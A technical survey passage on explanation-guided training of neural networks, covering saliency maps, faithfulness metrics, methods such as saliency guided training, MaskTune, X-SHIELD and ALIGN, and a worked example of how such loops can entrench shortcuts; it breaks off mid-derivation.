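# Training neural networks on their own post-hoc explanations: methods, evidence and the risk of circularity

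## Explanation masks and what it means to train on them

Explanation-guided training methods feed explanations of a neural network's predictions back into its training. In some of these methods, the explanations come from the network itself. A program scores how much each part of an input mattered to the prediction and turns the scores into a mask, which marks some parts to keep and others to hide. It then trains the network further on the masked input or on the mask. Researchers have built such loops mostly for image classifiers, and they often report that both the explanations and the accuracy improve. These loops risk circularity. If the network relies on the wrong features, its mask will mark the wrong features too, and further training may strengthen the mistake (entrenchment).

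### Classifiers and saliency maps

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. The network's last layer computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training uses only the labels, and many papers call it empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Two networks that reach the same probabilities from different parts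 of the image get the same loss, so a network can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, computed from the trained or partly trained model rather than supplied by its architecture. The relevant kind here is the saliency map, which gives a score to each pixel, region or word.

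Input gradients are the simplest way to get an explanation mask. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of each pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and that function's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The saliency map is the absolute value of those derivatives. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network and no annotation beyond the class labels. The method assumes that features with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction, an assumption made explicit in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021).

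The assumption can fail in very small cases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x, 0)$, whose output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although this one feature is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

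$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the small example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature correctly gets a score of 1. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Each explanation takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

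Grad-CAM works on regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where in the image some pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) took the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averaged it over the grid to get one weight per map. It then summed the maps with those weights and set negative values to zero. For the networks used in the paper, this produced a 14-by-14 heat map.

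LIME does not use gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switched off random subsets of words or image patches, recorded the classifier's output each time, and fitted a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the samples closest to the original. The linear model may use only a limited number of features, and its weights are the explanation. This works for any classifier, but it is slow. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes at the time. A training loop has to recompute explanations repeatedly for thousands of inputs, which favours faster methods like gradients and Grad-CAM.

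### From scores to a mask

A saliency map becomes an explanation mask when someone adds a rule for which features to keep, hide or weight. The rule may keep a fixed number of top-scoring features, or every feature that scores above a set fraction of the maximum. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects. A mask can also be soft, with values between 0 and 1. Researchers also have to fill the hidden areas, and have used black or grey patches, noise and shuffled pixels.

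Training can then use the mask in opposite ways. Hide-least training removes the lowest-scoring features and trains the model to produce the same output as before. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) describes a version that masks low-gradient features. Hide-most training removes the top-scoring features and trains the model to predict the correct label from what remains. Other systems train a second network, called a masker, to produce the mask.

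### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Whether such training improves explanations depends on what a good explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that papers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. They concluded that human judgement of explanations measures only plausibility, since a person who could tell whether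 an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a critic can always find an input where it fails.

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by erasing parts of the input and checking how the model's output changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text models, defines two scores for this. Let $f$ be the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted on the full input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of highlighted features.

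$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R \text{ only})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the highlighted features lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing them raised it. Low sufficiency is good because it means that the highlighted features alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

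A classifier might give the four-word review "Superb cast, wonderful script" a 0.96 probability of being positive. This probability and those below are invented.

| Highlighted words | f without them | f with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| superb, wonderful | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| cast | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

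Highlighting "superb" alone gives good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because "wonderful" still supports the prediction after "superb" is removed. Highlighting both words fixes this. Highlighting all four would give a perfect sufficiency score of zero without showing which words mattered, so scores are comparable only between highlights of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues therefore either kept as many top-scoring words as human annotators had marked on average in each dataset, or averaged scores over several fixed fractions of the text.

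Their results on film reviews show that a method can score higher on one property and lower on the other. Attention weights, which the network uses internally to combine words, agreed better with human highlights than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality), but LIME was more comprehensive (0.187 against 0.129). A random ranking of the words scored 0.058.

$f$ is based on the predicted class, whether or not that prediction is correct. If the review classifier had learned to associate the word "script" with good reviews and relied on little else, highlighting "script" would get excellent scores.

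### Masks from people and masks from the model

The idea of training on explanations owes a good deal to work in which people drew the masks. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had annotators mark features that should not matter, and penalised the network for having large input gradients there. Their loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

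The first term is ordinary cross-entropy over examples $n$ and classes $k$. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the annotator marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to marked features. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta$. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties.

One test of explanation masks used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Training with a mask that covered the squares returned test accuracy to the level for digits without them. The mask added information missing from the training data, that the square is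 irrelevant.

Collecting such facts takes labour, though sometimes less than one might expect. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained on photographs in which every landbird appeared over land and every waterbird over water. Using bounding boxes around the birds in only 1% of the training images raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%. In fields like medicine, an expert has to draw the boxes. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, argued from theory and experiment that low-quality masks can lower accuracy.

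A mask that the model makes for itself needs no human annotation, but it also adds no outside knowledge, since it is computed entirely from the network and its data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pointed out that calling a signal spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. A hospital tag on a hand X-ray has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if the tag correlates with age in the training set, nothing in the pixels or labels shows that the model shouldn't use it. Adebayo and colleagues also planted such signals in training data and had 200 people judge the resulting models. Participants who did not know what to look for failed to spot the problem, whichever of the tested explanation methods they were given.

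Ross and colleagues also tried masks made from the network's own gradients. Their "find-another-explanation" procedure trains an ordinary network, marks the features whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest, and trains a new network with a penalty on those features. It can repeat this, adding to the mask each time. On the digits with grey squares, one round recovered the clean accuracy without a human mask. This worked because the first network had relied on the square. If it had relied on the pen strokes, the same rule would have pushed the next network towards using the square, and in later rounds some networks did begin to rely on the square again. Ross and colleagues meant the procedure to produce several candidate models for an expert to choose from, so it still needs outside knowledge, but after training instead of before.

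A self-made mask might improve a model even if its choice of features is uninformative. Ross and colleagues noted that a mask marking every feature, which gives no information about which ones matter, shrinks all the gradients and can improve accuracy on new data by itself. Hiding parts of the input might also help regardless of which parts are hidden. Attributing an improvement to the explanation therefore requires a random-mask control, which uses the same training but chooses the hidden features at random.

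### Better explanations, better model

Papers on these loops tend to claim both that training on explanations improves the explanations and that it improves the model. There are good reasons to test these claims separately, since one may be true without the other.

For one thing, a saliency map can change while the predictions stay exactly the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, gave a two-line proof for gradients of the logits. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, and softmax cancels it:

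$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities and the loss do not change, but each logit's gradient shifts by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports a practical version, in which an extra loss term pushed the input gradients towards a meaningless block of pixels in the top left corner of every image. Accuracy matched that of ordinary training, but the gradient maps became useless. Grad-CAM maps also became uninterpretable, though the extra term did not target them.

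A network can produce clearer maps but classify less accurately. Srinivas and Fleuret trained an image network so that its gradients followed the structure of the data more closely. The gradient maps improved, but accuracy on a 100-class task fell from 78.01% to 72.20%, although it fell less with milder settings.

A model can also improve without its saliency maps improving. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) built images in which the class depended on the number of crosses, but the position of a small box indicated the correct class in training and the wrong class in testing. An ordinary network relied on the box and predicted the wrong class for the test images. A network trained with everything outside the crosses scrambled learned to count crosses, yet its saliency maps still highlighted the box. On medical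 images, training with expert masks helped when the test data differed from the training data, but the gains were not strongly related to how well the saliency maps matched the masks. That comparison measures plausibility, so it doesn't show whether faithfulness and accuracy changed together.

The most important case for self-made masks is a faithful explanation of a bad rule. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One word it relied on was "Posting", a part of the message header that appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. A person who sees that explanation can strip out the headers, but a hide-least loop would keep "Posting" and might hide words about religion that scored lower. The classifier could then depend more heavily on "Posting", scoring better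 on comprehensiveness and sufficiency but doing worse on any text without a newsgroup header.

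## How the training loops work

A loop that hides the parts of the input ranked least important by the explanation, and so would keep "Posting", needs only a few more lines of code than ordinary training. Other designs need a second network or a second stage of training. Some designs use the explanation to hide part of the input, while others use it to reweight the network's internal features, replace the labels or train another network.

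### Hiding the lowest-scoring features

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, proposed a hide-least method called saliency guided training. They argued that gradient maps are noisy because a small change to the input can change the gradients sharply. They reasoned that if gradients reflected what the network used, irrelevant features would have gradients near zero. They therefore changed the training to bring those gradients close to zero, instead of inventing another explanation method.

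For each batch of training examples, the program does the following:

1. It runs the batch through the network and computes the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature.
2. It sorts the features by gradient and picks out the $k$ lowest.
3. It copies each input, putting other values in place of those $k$ features.
4. It runs the copies through the same network, computes the loss below and updates the weights.

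$$L = \text{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P_c\log\frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for the full input, $\tilde x$ is the masked copy, $y$ is the label and CE is cross-entropy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two lists match and positive otherwise. Suppose a network assigns a photograph 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and assigns the masked copy 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then $0.9\log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23.

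The KL term reduces the output's gradients with respect to the hidden input features. For small changes, the output moves by roughly the sum, over these features, of each gradient times the change in that feature. Smaller gradients therefore make the outputs for the two inputs more similar, which lowers the loss. The KL term contains no label, and a network that gave every input the same probabilities would bring it to zero, but the cross-entropy term prevents this. Ismail and colleagues weighted the two terms equally ($\lambda = 1$) in all their experiments.

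They chose $k$, the number of features the algorithm hides, separately for each dataset, according to how much of a typical input is irrelevant. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are blank, so $k$ can be large for those images. Within a dataset, the algorithm hides the same number of features in every input, including inputs where most features matter.

In images and time series, the program fills the gaps with random values from the feature's normal range. In text, it ranks words by the summed gradient of the numbers that represent each word, then replaces each low-scoring word with the nearest high-scoring word before it. If "cast" and "script" score lowest in "Superb cast, wonderful script", the masked review reads "Superb superb, wonderful wonderful". This keeps the sentence the same length but makes it unnatural.

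Ismail and colleagues state that they aim to hide features with gradients near zero, which requires sorting the gradients by absolute size. Their published notation instead sorts them from the smallest value upwards, which would hide features with large negative gradients first. Those features are influential, as Ismail and colleagues note when they interpret their maps.

Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2025), in *X-SHIELD*, built a similar method that avoids this ambiguity. They divide each image into 64 equal squares, because a single pixel means little to a person, and score each square by the length of a vector:

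$$s_i = \left\lVert\left(\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial v_i}, \dots, \frac{\partial f_m}{\partial v_i}\right)\right\rVert$$

The vector holds the derivative of each of the $m$ outputs with respect to feature $v_i$. A square therefore scores high if it affects any class strongly, in either direction. The program paints the lowest-scoring squares with the average colour of the whole image. In the main experiments it hid 3% to 24% of the squares, or about two to fifteen.

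X-SHIELD adds the KL divergence in both directions:

$$L = \text{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + D_{KL}\big(p(\tilde x)\,\|\,p(x)\big) + D_{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)$$

A one-way divergence weights each class by its probability on one of the two inputs, so swapping the inputs changes the result. In the cat example, the reverse direction gives about 0.31 instead of 0.23, and X-SHIELD would add the two for a penalty of 0.54. Sevillano and colleagues preferred this symmetric sum because it gives the full and masked images equal influence, instead of requiring one output to resemble the other.

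As a random-mask control, they also defined R-SHIELD, which differs from X-SHIELD only in picking the squares at random.

### Hiding the highest-scoring features

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for stopping networks from relying on shortcuts. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on photographs that show most cows on grass and most camels in the desert can get a low loss from the background. MaskTune uses hide-most training to make the network learn from the rest of the picture.

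Ordinary training comes first and runs to completion. The program then makes one heat map for each training image with xGradCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and hides every location whose score is more than two standard deviations above that image's average:

$$\hat x = \mathbb{1}\big[A(x) \le \mu + 2\sigma\big]\odot x$$

$A(x)$ is the heat map enlarged to the size of the image, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The bracket equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, so pixels that fail the condition are set to zero. Finally, the program trains the same network for one more epoch (one pass through the training data) on the masked images, using the original labels and ordinary cross-entropy loss.

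Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose these settings by experiment. Thresholds at the mean or one standard deviation above it removed a large part of the image, while a threshold three standard deviations above it removed very little. They also tried soft masks and masks with a fixed number of pixels. They limited the last stage to one epoch at a small learning rate, such as the final rate from ordinary training, because longer training or a higher rate made the network lose useful features it had learned.

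The heat map explains the class to which the network assigns the highest probability, even when that class is wrong. In that case, the mask covers the evidence for the wrong class. For example, if the network classifies a cow in the desert as a camel because of the sand, the program hides the sand and trains the network to classify the image as a cow.

MaskTune resembles the "find-another-explanation" procedure of Ross and colleagues, but it hides features instead of penalising their gradients, and it continues training the same network instead of starting a new one. A mask has to cover a particular location, so MaskTune cannot hide a shortcut that is spread across the whole image. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give the example of a camera or medical scanner that slightly shifts all the pixel values in some images.

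The procedure leaves two models, one from before the masking and one from after it. For tasks where a system may decline to answer, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues combined them by multiplying their probabilities for a class and accepting the prediction only if the product exceeded a threshold. An image that only one model recognises gets a low product. The researchers set the threshold on held-out images so that the system would answer a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

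### A second network that draws the mask

The methods above use a fixed rule to turn a saliency map into a mask. Hong and colleagues, who had argued that low-quality masks can lower accuracy, instead trained a network to produce the mask. Their system, ALIGN, pairs an image classifier with this masker, a small convolutional network whose last layer gives each pixel a value between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep).

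The masker's loss rewards a mask $M(x)$ if the classifier recognises the correct class in the part that the mask keeps and fails to recognise it in the part that the mask hides:

$$d(x) = p_y\big(x\odot M(x)\big) - p_y\big(x\odot (1-M(x))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \big(d(x)-1\big)^2 + \lambda_1\lVert M(x)\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{smooth}}$$

$p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. If the classifier gives that class 0.9 on the kept part and 0.2 on the hidden part, then $d$ is 0.7 and the first term is 0.09. A mask that kept the entire image would also do well on this term, because the hidden part would be a black rectangle. The second term prevents this by penalizing every kept pixel. The third term averages the differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages speckled masks. The experiments used $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$.

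The classifier has its own loss:

$$L_{\text{clf}} = \text{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \lambda_3\,\text{BCE}\big(\Phi_y(x), M(x)\big) + \lambda_4 L_{\text{reg}}$$

$\Phi_y(x)$ is the classifier's Grad-CAM map for the correct class, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) measures how far that map is from the mask at each pixel. The last term uses blends of two training images from the same class. It rewards the classifier for labelling the blend correctly, for producing a heat map close to the same blend of the two images' heat maps, and for keeping that heat map sparse. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$ to 0.1 on one benchmark and 0.2 on the other, so both terms have much less weight than the labels.

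The classifier first trains alone for 200 iterations, without the alignment term. Over the next 100 iterations, the program alternates between updating the masker and the classifier, starting with the masker and keeping one network's weights fixed while it updates the other.

The classifier's own loss is computed only on full images, with the mask setting a target for its heat map. The masker learns which regions matter from the classifier's responses to masked images. If the classifier recognises cows by the grass, a mask that keeps the grass gets a low loss, and the alignment term then pulls the classifier's heat map towards the grass.

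### Explanations as weights

A training loop can also use an explanation to strengthen or weaken features inside the network without hiding anything. *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) tests this on few-shot classification, where a model has to recognise new classes from a handful of examples. In each training episode, the model gets a few classes, typically five, with one or five labelled images per class, and has to sort further images into those classes. In the cross-domain version, the model trains on general photographs and is tested on specialised collections of birds, cars, places or plants.

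Their explanations come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from a score for one class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\,\frac{z_i w_{ij}}{y_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(y_j)}$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $z_i$ is the activity of input neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them, and $y_j$ is the total input to neuron $j$. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a neuron with relevance 1 receives 3 units from one input and 1 unit from another, the first input gets a relevance of about 0.75 and the second about 0.25. Sun and colleagues used this rule for fully connected layers. For convolutional layers, they used a variant that passes back only positive contributions.

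Each training episode has four steps. The model makes its ordinary prediction $p$. LRP then explains the final classifier for each candidate label, which gives relevance scores for the features entering that classifier. The program divides the scores by the largest absolute score, so that they lie between −1 and 1, and multiplies every feature by one plus its relevance. A feature with relevance 0.5 grows by half, one with relevance 0 stays as it was, and one with relevance −1 disappears. Finally, the classifier makes a second prediction, $p_{\text{lrp}}$, from the reweighted features, and both predictions enter the loss:

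$$L = \xi\,\text{CE}(y, p) + \lambda\,\text{CE}(y, p_{\text{lrp}})$$

Some few-shot models have no trainable classifier and simply compare images by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity scores can be positive for every class, and in that case the explanations for different classes come out nearly alike. Sun and colleagues therefore converted the similarities into probabilities and started LRP from

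$$R_c = \log\left(\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}(K-1)\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With five classes, a probability of 0.2 is no better than chance and gives a starting relevance of zero. A probability of 0.6 gives about 1.8, and anything below 0.2 gives a negative number.

For these similarity-based models, Sun and colleagues could drop the ordinary prediction from the loss ($\xi = 0$). Models with trainable classifiers hardly converged without it. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a poor classifier produces explanations that make little sense, and these disrupt its training from the start. So they kept the ordinary loss at full weight for those models, and halved the weight of the explanation-guided prediction when each class had only one labelled example.

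### Explanations as labels

*Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2020) changes the labels and leaves the input as it is. The idea comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the output probabilities of a larger one, called the teacher. If the teacher gives a picture of a truck probabilities of 0.9 for "truck" and 0.07 for "automobile", its output contains the information that trucks look like automobiles, which the label "truck" alone does not. Gu and colleagues looked for this information in the network's own saliency maps.

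They compute a separate map for every class. For the truck picture, the "truck" map marks the pixels that bear on the answer "truck", the "automobile" map marks those that bear on "automobile", and so on. Classes with similar maps presumably resemble each other. The new target gives the correct class a fixed share $\alpha$ and divides the rest according to how closely each class's map $e_k$ matches the map $e_y$ of the correct class:

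$$q_y = \alpha, \qquad q_k = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\cos(e_k, e_y)+1}{\sum_{m\neq y}\big(\cos(e_m, e_y)+1\big)}$$

Take three classes and $\alpha = 0.9$, the value that Gu and colleagues used for their convolutional networks. If the "automobile" map has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the "truck" map and the "frog" map has −0.2, then "automobile" gets two thirds of the remaining 0.1 and "frog" gets one third. The network trains towards 0.9, 0.067 and 0.033 instead of 1, 0 and 0. The full loss adds a small term for the original label:

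$$L = \text{CE}(p, q) + 0.1\,\text{CE}(p, y)$$

This design sets the targets from how similar the maps are to one another, then discards the locations they highlight. Two networks' maps could highlight entirely different parts of the truck and still produce the same targets. Softened labels are also known to help on their own, because they discourage overconfidence. To control for this, Gu and colleagues shuffled the shares among the wrong classes.

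### A critic that learns from the explanations

In *Learning by Self-Explaining*, Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) judged an explanation by whether another network could use it to do the task. Their method has two networks, a learner and a critic, and four stages called Fit, Explain, Reflect and Revise. In the version for ordinary image classifiers, the two networks have the same architecture.

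In Fit, the learner goes through ordinary training. In Explain, the program computes a map for each image in a chosen subset by multiplying the input by its gradient:

$$e = x\odot\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

The multiplication carries some of the picture over into the explanation, so the critic does not need to see the original image. In Reflect, the critic trains for one epoch to predict the class of each image from its explanation. Its average loss is the feedback, and a high loss means that the explanations of different classes were hard to tell apart. In Revise, the learner trains for an epoch on both tasks at once:

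$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\text{CE}\big(c(e), y\big)$$

$c(e)$ is the critic's prediction from the explanation. The program repeats the last three stages for a set number of rounds and starts each round with a fresh critic, which Stammer and colleagues found worked better. They set $\lambda$ to 100 or more to keep the learner from concentrating on its own predictions, whereas Hong and colleagues weighted their alignment term at 0.1 or 0.2. The two numbers multiply different losses and are not strictly comparable, but a $\lambda$ of 100 clearly gives the learner's explanations a lot of weight in training.

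After the last round, the program stores the learner's explanations for the whole training set. It then trains the learner once more on the labels, with a penalty for explanations that differ from the stored ones. Stammer and colleagues kept the label loss in Revise so that the learner would not produce useful explanations that its own predictions did not depend on. A shared loss encourages this dependence but does not guarantee it. The gradient in $e$ is taken for the correct class, so the explanation already depends on the label that the critic has to predict from it.

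The same four stages can work without saliency maps. In one variant, the learner first recognises concepts like wing colour and then classifies the bird from them. It proposes several logical rules for each class, and a reasoning program estimates how well each rule fits the images. The learner then trains to use the best rule. Another variant uses a model that answers questions about pictures. The training loop prompts the model to complete its answer with "because", samples several completions and has a separate language model rank them. The model then trains on the correct answer and the top-ranked explanation.

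### How the designs differ

At the start of training, a network's saliency maps are almost random, and Gu and colleagues warn that training on them misleads the network. They therefore begin with ordinary training, which took 10 of the 50 epochs in their experiment on handwritten digits. The 200 warm-up iterations of ALIGN and the Fit stage of Learning by Self-Explaining have the same purpose, and MaskTune uses explanations only after ordinary training is over. Saliency guided training instead starts hiding features with the first batch, when its gradient-based ranking of them means little, and relies on the ordinary loss to make the gradients informative.

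The more often a method recomputes its explanations, the more feedback there is. In saliency guided training and X-SHIELD, each update changes the gradients that choose the next mask, so a preference for some feature can build up over thousands of steps. The basic version of MaskTune computes its masks once and keeps them fixed during the final epoch of training. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tested an iterative version on data with several shortcuts.

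Methods also differ in whether training can change the explanation directly. When a method hides the bottom $k$ features, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the same features hidden, so the choice of features has a derivative of zero and gradient descent cannot adjust it. The weights still change, and the next ranking may differ, but only as a side effect. ALIGN and Learning by Self-Explaining instead put a continuous explanation map into the loss, so training adjusts the weights to change the map. Because the map contains a derivative of the network, this requires second derivatives, as does the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Saliency maps can change while predictions stay the same, as Srinivas and Fleuret proved for gradients, so this training may change only the explanations.

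Sevillano and colleagues describe the choice of what to put in place of hidden features as non-trivial, because most image networks have no input that means "missing". A square filled with the image's average colour still has visible edges. Zeros are harmless on a digit with a black background, where they look like more background, but they leave dark holes in a photograph. Random values avoid a uniform patch but add noise. In each case the network is trained on images that would not otherwise be in its training data.

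| Method | When it recomputes the explanation | Do gradients flow through the explanation? | What replaces hidden features | Class explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency guided training (Ismail and colleagues) | Every batch | No | Random values; in text, the previous high-scoring word | The assigned class |
| X-SHIELD (Sevillano and colleagues) | Every batch | No | The image's average colour | All classes together |
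| MaskTune (Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues) | Once, after ordinary training | No | Zeros | The predicted class |
| ALIGN (Hong and colleagues) | Every iteration after warm-up | Yes, through the heat map; the mask is a fixed target | Darker pixels, only in the masker's loss | The correct class |
| Relevance weights (Sun and colleagues) | Every episode | Not specified | Nothing; features grow or shrink | Each candidate class |
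| Labels from maps (Gu and colleagues) | Throughout training after warm-up | No; the maps only set targets | Nothing | Every class, one map each |
| Learning by Self-Explaining (Stammer and colleagues) | Every round | Yes | Nothing; the critic sees the map | The correct class |

The last column matters because the correct class is known only during training. A method that explains the correct class uses the label to produce the explanation, while MaskTune explains the class the network currently predicts. Sevillano and colleagues combined all the outputs partly so that their method would work on tasks other than classification.

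### What the loops cost

Saliency guided training takes roughly three times as long as ordinary training. Ismail and colleagues timed both methods on the same GPU using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary epoch took about 24 seconds and a saliency guided epoch about 75. The guided network also needed slightly more epochs to converge, 124 against 118. These figures imply about 47 minutes of ordinary training and 155 minutes of guided training. The extra time comes from computing the gradients that rank the features and from running every image through the network a second time in masked form. Storing the masked batch also doubles the memory needed.

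X-SHIELD needs the same kind of extra work. To save training time, Sevillano and colleagues used equal squares instead of outlining objects, and gradients instead of LIME. Even so, a full epoch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, took about a day. They shortened the epochs for that dataset and tested only one setting, with 3% of the squares hidden.

MaskTune needs much less computation, because it adds only one round of heat maps and one epoch. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained their networks for 100 epochs on some datasets and 20 on another, so the extra epoch lengthened training by 1% to 5%, not counting the heat maps. The relevance weights of Sun and colleagues add no trainable parameters, and LRP passes back only through the final classifier, not through the much larger image encoder. Gu and colleagues can compute the maps for all classes in a single backward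 pass, which they say takes less computation than training a separate teacher.

Learning by Self-Explaining is by far the slowest loop. Stammer and colleagues needed about 0.71 seconds to take one batch through the Explain, Reflect and Revise stages, more than 200 times the 0.003 seconds that ordinary training took. Part of the gap exists because ordinary training runs on highly optimised code, and better engineering could narrow it. But the loop would still have to train a critic within the learner's training, which Stammer and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck.

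Tuning adds to all of these figures, because the best number of features to hide or the best weight for the explanation varies between datasets. Sevillano and colleagues compared eight settings between 3% and 24% on their smaller datasets, which meant training eight networks instead of one.

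## What theory predicts: when a loop corrects a model and when it entrenches it

A loop can weaken or strengthen a shortcut, depending largely on how much the model relies on it when the masking begins. A model with two input features is small enough to work through by hand.

### One training step in a model with two features

The model takes a shortcut $x_s$ and a true cause $x_c$, multiplies each by a weight, and converts the total into the probability that the label is 1:

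$$p = \sigma(w_s x_s + w_c x_c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the shortcut has a weight of 3, the true cause has a weight of 1, both inputs equal 1, and the correct label is 1. The total is 4, so the output is $\sigma(4) = 0.982$. The prediction is right, but mainly because of the shortcut.

In ordinary training, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each weight is $p-1$ times the input, or −0.018 for both. Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative, so both rise by 0.018 times the learning rate, and the gap between them stays at 2. The learning rate also multiplies every change below.

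Hide-least training first ranks the features. The derivative of the output with respect to an input is $p(1-p)$ times that input's weight, which gives 0.053 for the shortcut and 0.018 for the true cause. The program therefore hides the true cause. Setting its value to 0 lowers the total to 3 and the output to $q = \sigma(3) = 0.953$. Ismail and colleagues fill hidden pixels with random values, so the zero is a simplification, but the loss here is theirs, with the same penalty weight of 1. If $z$ is the full total and $\tilde z$ the masked total, the KL divergence has the derivatives

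$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(z-\tilde z) = 0.01766, \qquad \frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial \tilde z} = q-p = -0.02944$$

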